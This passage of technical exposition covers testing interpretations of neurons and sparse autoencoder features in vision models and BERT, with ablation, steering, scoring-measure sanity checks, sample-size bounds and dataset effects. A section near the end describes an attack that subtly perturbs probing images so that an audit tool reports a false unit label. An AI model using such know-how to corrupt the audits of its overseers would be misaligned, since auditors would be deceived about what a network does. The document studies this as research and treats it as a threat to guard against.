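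They labeled units by comparing activation maps with the objects that a segmentation program found in the finished pictures. To measure what a set of units $U$ contributes to an object $c$, they compared pictures made with the units forced on, $x_i$, and with the units set to zero, $x_a$:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $s_c$ is 1 at pixels that show the object and 0 elsewhere. Trying every possible set of 20 units out of 512 would take too long. The program instead gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1, starting from its IoU, and adjusted the strengths to increase $\delta$ while a penalty kept them small.

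Units with high overlap scores did affect the output. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" from a generator of church scenes. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

Some objects were harder to remove than others. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object eliminated most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that a generator learns to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines a scene. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units help to draw the objects that were hard to remove. In a generator of living rooms, for example, 65 units in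 one layer matched sofas.

Forcing 20 door units on at one position often added a door to a building, with a size and style that suited it. This worked especially well where there was already a window. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The researchers traced the change through later layers and found a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The door units therefore influence whether a door appears, but later layers can cancel their effect where a door would be out of place. How those layers do this remains unexplained.

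Bau and colleagues also used removal to test an interpretation people had made from top images. They looked at the ten top images of each unit and picked 20 units whose images had visible flaws. They then generated pictures that strongly activated these units and removed the units. The FID score, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, improved from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left the score at 43.17. Raters preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time.

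Removal could also settle disagreements about labels. People who saw one unit's top 20 images called it "sofa", but dissection labeled it "ceiling" after counting the unit's activations over 1,000 pictures. Switching the unit off and measuring how much sofa and ceiling area disappears would show which one it helps to draw.

### Training without selective units

Removing a unit shows what happens to a network that learned with that unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added the average class selectivity of all the units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimizes:

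$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They did not apply this term to the output layer, whose units have to be selective, and they trained 20 networks at each value of $\alpha$.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
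| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About two points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Five times lower | 0.5 points lower |

Rewarding selectivity always hurt. In the ResNet-18, accuracy fell significantly at the weakest setting and dropped to about 25% at a strong one.

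A network trained with the penalty could still have selective directions that no longer line up with single units, as in the rotation experiment. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. The penalty lowered this maximum too, so training had reduced selectivity rather than only rotating it. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The evidence against rotation is therefore weakest in late layers, where Network Dissection finds most object detectors.

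Leavitt and Morcos conclude that networks don't need class-selective units to classify images well. This refutes the general claim that networks depend on such units for their performance. But an ordinary AlexNet may still use its bed unit to recognize bedrooms, even if a different network succeeds without one. Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a concept. For example, a unit could respond only to a certain curve, but if that curve were equally common in every class, the unit's class selectivity would be close to zero and the penalty would barely affect it.

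Selective units might also matter mainly while a network is learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does more damage in the first passes through the training images than later. But the networks that Leavitt and Morcos penalized for selectivity from the start learned well, so early selectivity may help without being necessary.

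### Substitutes and unnatural activations

A unit can be important even if removing it doesn't change the network's answer. Suppose two units each add 8 points of evidence for "bedroom" whenever a bed is present, and the network needs 5 points to give that answer. Removing either unit leaves 8 points, so the answer stays the same, but removing both leaves none. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

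Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Amjad and colleagues (2018), which confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the damage from removing single units. When many units were removed together, however, selectivity appeared to be beneficial. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that an image classifier still gave the correct cat breed an average probability of 0.83 after the random removal of 70% of the channels.

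The more units a researcher switches off at once, the less the remaining activations resemble anything the later layers received during training. Some of the damage may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Even with a single unit, the constant it is set to matters. Morcos and colleagues expected an unlikely value to do extra harm, and found that setting units to their averages hurt performance more than setting them to zero.

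A likely reason is that zero is a normal value for units whose negative totals the network sets to zero. If a lamp unit has an activation of 50 on 1% of images and zero on the rest, its average is 0.5, which it never takes on any image. Zero means "no lamp", so setting the unit to 0.5 on every image would add a faint lamp signal to images without lamps. For units that take both positive and negative values, as in CLIP's running sums, zero doesn't mean that the feature is absent, and the average may be the better choice.

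### Whether the damage fits the label

If removing a unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms, that shows the network uses the unit to recognize bedrooms, but doesn't confirm that the unit detects beds. Removing a unit that detects pillows, lamps or soft rectangular shapes could cause the same loss. The pattern of losses across classes is more informative. Removing a bed unit should lower accuracy on youth hostels as well as bedrooms, and removing a wheel unit should lower it on several kinds of vehicles.

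Zhou and colleagues tested this connection statistically. They trained a simple program to predict, from a unit's IoU with every Broden concept, which scene class would be harmed most by removing the unit. They trained it on units from three AlexNets, and it was correct for 38.7% of the units in two others. Picking one of the 365 classes at random would be correct 0.3% of the time, though always picking the most common answer would do better. Overlap scores therefore help predict which class depends most on a unit, but the program uses a unit's scores for all concepts together, so its success doesn't confirm any single label.

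The 2026 paper on cat breeds has the same limitation. It ranks channels by how strongly their reconstructed images concentrate on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. Removing 70% of the channels, starting with those most concentrated on the tail, lowered the average probability of "Birman" to 0.61, compared with 0.88 when removal started with the least concentrated. The top-ranked channels clearly matter more for this class, but they could be responding to fur, color or a curved outline rather than to tails.

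Removing the labeled object from a photograph tests whether a unit's label is accurate, while removing the unit from the network tests how the network uses it. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels this way for units in a ResNet-50, using an image generator to erase the labeled object and keep the rest of the scene. In the examples they show, the units' activations fell. Sometimes the generator failed to erase the object or added flaws of its own, so a test may fail because of a bad edit rather than a wrong label.

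In vision transformers, a unit may be active in one part of an image because of something in another part, since each patch receives information from all the others. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compares two ways of choosing the responsible patches in CLIP. One picks the patches where a sparse autoencoder feature is most active, and the other estimates how much each patch contributed to the activation. Restoring patches in order of estimated contribution recovered the feature's activation much more effectively than restoring them in order of how active the feature was there. Labels based on where a feature is active, as in Network Dissection, can therefore describe the wrong part of the image.

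### Changing sparse autoencoder features

To remove a sparse autoencoder feature, the researcher encodes a layer's activations, changes that feature, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer. Decoding never reproduces the original activations exactly, so some of the change in output comes from the autoencoder. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which amplifies features to improve CLIP's classifications, reports that the method can lower accuracy when the autoencoder reconstructs the images' activations poorly.

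Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a classifier of 70 aircraft families and chose eight features whose top patches looked meaningful, such as landing gear or fuselage windows. He set each feature to zero and compared the effect with two controls, one that removed a random feature and one that only encoded and decoded the activations. He also blurred the patch that activated the feature most and, for comparison, a random patch. He concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several features and image regions.

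His examples also show why a lower score for a class after a feature is removed is weak evidence for that feature's label. One feature's top patches mostly show rear landing gear, with some engines, but all come from images of Boeing 737s. If removing this feature lowered the score for "737", the drop would fit the labels "landing gear", "engine" and "anything typical of a 737" equally well.

Forcing can test labels more directly in CLIP, because it can compare an image with thousands of words instead of a fixed set of classes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one feature at a time to a very high value on every patch and recorded which words became more probable. Forcing one feature moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". Of 12,000 features tested in a late layer, 1,322 counted as steerable, and about 100 of these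 could move all the probability to a single word.

A feature passes the threshold for "steerable" if it spreads the probability evenly over fewer than ten words, even if they are as unrelated as "carrot" and "organization". A failure is also hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may have no effect on the output, may work only together with others, or may represent something missing from the word list. The forced values may also be too far from normal for the later layers to process properly.

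Single neurons and features were steerable at similar rates, 10–15%. In samples of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features reached about 550 of 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. At least part of this difference arises because the autoencoder has far more features than the layer has neurons.

Joseph and colleagues also made predictions that could have failed. If certain features represent blond hair, suppressing them should make CLIP rely less on hair color when it classifies the gender of people in photographs, and accuracy on that task did improve. Suppressing features for written text likewise made CLIP harder to fool with a misleading word on a photograph. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar test with birds, where changing features for plumage color or beak shape altered CLIP's choice of species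 in the expected way. These experiments test both whether a feature's label is right and whether CLIP uses the feature, because the label implies which answers should change and which should stay the same.

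## Testing the scores themselves

The same unit can do well on one score and poorly on another. The invented lamp unit, for example, had a precision of 0.95 among its 60 top images but an informedness of only 0.33. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the scores themselves by making a correct label worse on purpose and checking whether the score went down.

### Two lists of numbers

Most checks compare two lists. One holds the unit's activation $a_i$ on each input. The other holds a value $c_i$, which is 1 if the input shows the concept, 0 if it doesn't, or a probability in between. The score is a function of the two lists, $s(a, c)$. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 studies into this scheme. The studies differ in the formula for $s$, in the collection of inputs, and in whether an input is an image, a pixel or a word. Their labels $c_i$ also come from different sources, such as an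 annotated dataset, human raters, a model like CLIP, or the prompts for an image generator.

Even the forced-choice experiments fit the scheme, with a set of reference photographs in place of a named concept. Comparing MILAN's phrases with human-written ones doesn't fit, because that comparison doesn't use the unit's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues also distrust such comparisons because many units have no single correct description. The scheme also leaves out tests of use, which they consider perhaps its most significant limitation.

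The "pets" unit from the first section shows why the formula matters. If the six pictures are ordered dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo, the unit's list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The list for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the list for "animal" is all ones.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

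A rater who sees only the two dogs and the cat has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", because both labels fit all three images and so have a precision of 1. When raters judge a label by the top images alone, their approval measures only precision. This applies to the 2014 raters and, roughly, to those who voted on Network Dissection's labels.

### Deleting and adding labels

The two sanity checks generalize this example. The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. This simulates an interpretation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. To simulate one that is too broad, the extra labels test keeps all the labels and gives the same label to randomly chosen other inputs, until about twice as many inputs have it.

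Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. They tested real units in eight settings, including output units, hidden units and linear probes in vision and language models. They also simulated ideal units that are active exactly when the concept is present. A measure passes if the score falls for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests. The percentages below are for the real units.

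| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUPRC, reversed | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| CLIP-Dissect's type of score | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
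| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| AUC, reversed | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as the truth | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as the truth | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
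| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fails |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The version that passes the tests ranks inputs by their concept labels and treats the unit's activity as the ground truth. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues and Beattie and colleagues did the reverse, ranking detections or patches by activation. That version failed only for ideal units whose concept is present in half of the inputs, so the failure hardly matters for rarer concepts such as wheels or sofas.

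The failures of precision and recall follow from their definitions. Precision is the fraction of strongly activating inputs that have the label, so adding labels can't lower it. Recall is the fraction of labeled inputs that strongly activate the unit. Deleting labels at random leaves recall the same on average, because a random half of the lamps activates the unit about as often as all the lamps do. Recall therefore falls only by chance, for about half of the units.

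Several results from earlier sections rely on measures that fail these tests. Informedness, which Gale and colleagues used, is a rescaled version of balanced accuracy, so it should have the same weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice task closely resembles the reversed AUC, which scores broad readings too highly.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, with 50 in each class. An ideal ladybug unit would be active on the 50 ladybug photographs and no others. Deleting half of the ladybug labels would make the label miss half of what the unit detects, and IoU would fall from 1 to 25/50, or 0.5. Accuracy would fall only from 1 to 49,975/50,000, or 0.9995, because the 49,950 photographs of other classes would still count as correct.

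If $\gamma$ is the share of inputs that show the concept, deleting half of the labels lowers an ideal unit's accuracy by $\gamma/2$ and its AUC, as INVERT calculates it, by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

Both go to zero as the concept gets rarer. IoU falls by 0.5 no matter how rare the concept is, because it leaves out inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive.

| Fall in the score of an ideal unit | Concept on 50% of inputs | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
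|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, half of the labels deleted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation, half of the labels deleted | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy, half of the labels deleted | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| INVERT's AUC, half of the labels deleted | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Correlation on a top-and-random sample, labels doubled | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

Top-and-random sampling, common in work on language models, reduces the labeling needed. Half of the sample comes from the inputs that activate the unit most, and half is drawn at random from the whole collection. Oikarinen and colleagues use 25 inputs for each half. If 50 of 50,000 photographs wrongly have the label "ladybug", the chance that 25 random ones include any of them is about 2.5%. The sample therefore usually contains no sign that the label is too broad, and the correlation behaves much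 like precision. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each sampled input by how many inputs it represents.

The invented lamp unit shows how far the measures can diverge. These scores are calculated from its table of activations:

| Measure | Lamp unit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting the top 60 images as strongly active | 0.99 |
| Precision among the top 60 images | 0.95 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.68 |
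| Correlation | 0.11 |
| IoU at the best threshold | 0.07 |

The two measures in this table that pass the sanity checks give the unit its lowest scores.

One objection is that real mistakes aren't random. Someone who reads a beagle unit too broadly calls it "dog" rather than attaching "beagle" to arbitrary photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower categories from ImageNet, and the same five measures still passed.

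Passing is only a minimum requirement, though. Neither check uses a wrong label that nearly always occurs together with the right one, so a measure can pass and still prefer "sky" to "blue". Cosine similarity passes despite a flaw of its own. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of units trained to recognize bird attributes, its ability to pick out the correct labels dropped almost to zero. The next layer could absorb such a constant, so the change has no functional importance. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts each list's average first:

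$$s_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}.$$

Tests with generated images can't simply switch to a better measure. CoSy counts only its generated pictures as showing the concept, although some of the control photographs may show it too. Its labels are therefore incomplete, and a measure sensitive to missing labels would penalize correct descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall from generated pictures and precision from raters' judgments of top images, then combining the two into F1. This works only if both are measured at the same threshold. AlexNet's unit 1199 has a precision of 0.98 at one threshold and a recall of at least 0.82 at another, which would combine into an F1 of 0.89, but its F1 is below 0.1 at either threshold alone.

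### Units with a known function

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose function they knew, mostly output units of classifiers. With each measure, they scored every unit against every candidate concept and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarized each ranking by its AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

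| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 |
| Precision | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.661 |
| Rank correlation | 0.085 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always rank pairs in the same order. The measures that passed the sanity checks score highest, but recall is only 0.01 behind IoU, so this test alone would be a poor reason to reject recall. Rank correlation scores lowest because it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs that neither contain the concept nor strongly activate the unit.

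IoU needs a threshold to divide activations into "active" and "not active", which discards how strong each activation was. Suppose a unit's activations on four images are 100, 60, 10 and 0, and the threshold is 50. A concept present only in the first image and one present only in the second both have an IoU of 0.5, but their correlations with the unit's activations are 0.83 and 0.25. A single threshold also rarely suits every unit. The researchers chose the best threshold for each measure on a separate 5% of the units, so Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% threshold might score lower than the 0.814 in the table.

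Hidden units may behave differently from output units, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking. They are more confident about the sanity checks, because the problem with rare concepts follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the kind of unit.

### How many images a score needs

A sound measure can still give a wrong answer if it is computed on too few images. Yan and colleagues treat labeling a unit as the inverse of machine learning. Training searches for a network that matches fixed labels, while labeling searches for a concept that matches a fixed unit. In both cases, the best match on a limited sample may score well partly by luck.

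Their limit on the error, used earlier to judge long formulas, starts from a standard result for one concept chosen in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score $\hat{s}$ is off by $r$ or more:

$$P\big(|\hat{s} - s| \geq r\big) \leq 2e^{-2nr^2},$$

where $s$ is the score on an unlimited supply of similar inputs and $n$ is the number of independent inputs that count. With a list of $|C|$ concepts, any of them could be the lucky one. The chance that at least one score is off by $r$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2|C|e^{-2nr^2}$. Setting this sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

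$$n = \frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2r^2}.$$

For Broden's 1,197 concepts, 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and an error of at most 0.02, the numerator is about 10.8 and the denominator is 0.0008, so $n$ is about 13,500. Doubling the number of concepts would add fewer than 900 inputs, but halving the error would require four times as many inputs. The guarantee is weaker for the winning label than for a single score, because the winning label's true score may be up to $2r$, here 0.04, below that of the best label.

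For accuracy, every input counts toward $n$, but for IoU, only inputs where the unit is active or the concept is present do. (The paper's summary of the formulas defines these quantities as shares of the dataset, but the formula works only if they are counts, as they are in the appendix's derivation.) If a unit is active on 0.5% of inputs and a concept is present on 1%, at most 1.5% of inputs count, so getting 13,500 that count requires a dataset of about 900,000 inputs.

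Broden has far more pixels than that, but pixels in the same image are not independent. A lamp that covers 5,000 pixels is closer to one observation than to 5,000. An average object concept occurs in 491 images. If the unit activates strongly in about as many other images, $n$ is roughly 1,000 and the error limit is again 0.07, which exceeds Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04.

The error is usually much smaller than the limit, because the limit has to hold for any true score, including 0.5, where random variation is largest. At a true IoU of 0.06 with 1,000 independent images, the typical error for one concept is below 0.01. But differences of a few thousandths between the best label and the runner-up still deserve little trust.

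Yan and colleagues simulated the search with 1,000 concepts of different frequencies, and the error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as their theory predicts. Accuracy converged fastest, but that is little reason to prefer it, since it is stable partly because a rare concept barely affects it. When a concept occurs in one image out of 1,000, AUC needs about 1,000 times as many images as accuracy for the same guarantee.

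### Drawing the images again

The bootstrap is a more practical way to measure how much a label depends on which images happen to be in the collection. The computer draws $N$ images at random from a collection of $N$, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Yan and colleagues made 100 such collections, labeled the unit with each one and counted how often it got each label. They then listed the labels, starting with the most frequent, until they covered 95 of the 100 runs. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took about 30% longer than one, because the computer had to calculate the activations only once.

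They applied this to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, using Broden's images and concepts for both.

| Network | Share of runs won by the most frequent label: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

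Network Dissection's labels were more stable on the ResNet-50, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the method's use of location helps. That wasn't enough to keep labels stable on the ConvNeXt, where the most frequent label came up in just over a quarter of the runs, so a single Network Dissection label for such a unit would depend largely on chance.

The researchers also prove a lower limit on the chance that the list contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other by a fixed margin. The first assumption fails for a unit that detects the corner of a room, because Broden has no label for that concept. When other concepts score almost as high as the right one, the margin must be small, which increases the number of inputs needed. With 1,197 concepts and a margin of 0.01, the formula above requires more than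 200,000 independent inputs to get the right label in a single run with 95% certainty.

Another weakness is that the proof treats the 100 runs as independent, although all of them draw on the same images. If the original collection contains no horses, none of the 100 collections drawn from it will. A label that wins every run can still be wrong. For example, a unit that responds to blue could be labeled "sky" in all 100 runs.

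### Other photographs, other labels

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) varied the kind of photograph by running Network Dissection separately on two parts of Broden, 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal. The network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. In its last layer before the output, 123 units passed the cutoff of 0.04 with both sets of images.

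| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU of the ADE20K label | IoU of the Pascal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Car | Car | 0.218 | 0.156 |
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

About half of the units received very different labels (60 by the count in the main text, 69 in the full list in the appendix). This happened even to units with high scores. Unit 257 looks like an excellent bus detector in Pascal, with an IoU of 0.279, but its ADE20K label is "tent".

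The two image sets differ in what they show and how often. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images usually show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. The threshold for strong activity also depends on the image set, so there is always a top 0.5% of activations, even if the set lacks whatever activates the unit most.

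A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could explain such a pair of labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation for most units, because both concepts passed the cutoff in only seven of the 69 cases. But very rare concepts can't reach the cutoff at all, so a low score for "horse" in a collection with few horses is only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to horses. Some units may also detect a simpler pattern that the two labels share. Unit 384 could be responding to circles, since washing machines have round doors and bicycles have wheels. Photographs of clocks and plates would test this.

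Directions learned from labels had the same problem. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers learned one direction from each of the two sets of images. Each direction usually identified the concept well in the set it was learned from, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.1.

They advise using images similar to the network's training images. Of the two sets, ADE20K is closer to this network's training photographs. When they retrained only the last layer to imitate the original network's answers, the retrained network matched those answers 75.7% of the time on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. The advice makes sense for describing what a unit does in normal use, but a second, different collection is more informative about how the unit responds to something unusual.

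### Noise and deliberate changes

Even small changes to the same photographs can change a unit's label. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the images used to probe a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on pixel values between 0 and 1, leaves the photographs looking unchanged to a person.

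| Standard deviation of the noise | Units with a new Network Dissection label | Units with a new MILAN description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

These figures are for the last convolutional layer. Network Dissection's labels changed less in earlier layers. Of these figures, the paper's abstract gives only MILAN's 28% for noise of 0.02, which is nearly five times Network Dissection's. The comparison is rough, because a MILAN description counts as new when its BERTScore similarity to the old one is at most 0.642, a threshold the researchers chose after judging 500 pairs by hand. Slight noise can also change which images activate a unit most, and MILAN depends on those images.

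Someone who wants a particular label can do far more damage. For unit $i$, its current label $c$ and a target label $t$, the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ to each selected image $x$ that minimizes

$$\bar{a}_{i,c}(x + \delta) - \bar{a}_{i,t}(x + \delta),$$

where $\bar{a}_{i,c}$ is the unit's average activation on the pixels with label $c$. The change makes the unit less active on, say, buses and more active on beds. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, so the picture looks the same.

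Srivastava and colleagues made a bus detector appear to detect beds by altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, changing no pixel by more than 3/255. The unit's new IoU for "bed" was 0.17, which would rank near the top of MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet. When the aim was any different label, they changed 96% of the labels in the VGG-16's last convolutional layer by altering fewer than 10% of the images by at most 4/255. Forcing a specific label was harder and succeeded for 57% of units in that layer, with changes of up to 6/255. Labels for textures and colors were harder to change than those for objects, parts, scenes and materials.

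This attack leaves the network unchanged, unlike the attacks on feature visualization. The score is correct for the altered images, because the unit is active where they show beds, but it is wrong for ordinary photographs.

An attack like this has to be deliberate. It threatens an auditor who accepts probing images from the network's developer, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that auditors often can't collect their own for every task. Checking the network's accuracy on the images wouldn't help much, since accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in a similar attack on MILAN. An auditor with even a modest set of independent photographs could compare the labels from both sets. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that many labels would differ even without tampering, so a mismatch would justify a closer look at the unit but would not prove fraud.

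### One neuron with three readings

What a unit appears to detect can look clear and convincing in one collection of data but be different in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activate single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

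To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random sample.

| Ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences of a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences of a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
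| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, which matches what Szegedy and colleagues had reported for images. This doesn't contradict Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, because that experiment used overlap scores on a whole collection. It also studied a layer that sets negative values to zero, which BERT's last layer doesn't do.

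Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to mistakes by the people who judged the sentences, but mainly to two properties of the data. First, the collections occupy regions of BERT's activation space distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be near each other and have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything.

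Some directions do have meaning within a single dataset. In the novels, 27% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as activation increased, but only 7% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers therefore distinguish concepts that hold along a direction in every dataset from those that hold in only one, and recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

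Oikarinen and colleagues think another cause is that the readings came only from top sentences and so were tested only for precision. A measure that counts misses would rule out "questions about songs" if most such questions left neuron 221 inactive. It would not help if the neuron responded to songs among Quora questions and to dates in Wikipedia, because the reading would then correlate well with the neuron's activity on Quora, and only sentences from elsewhere could show that it was wrong.
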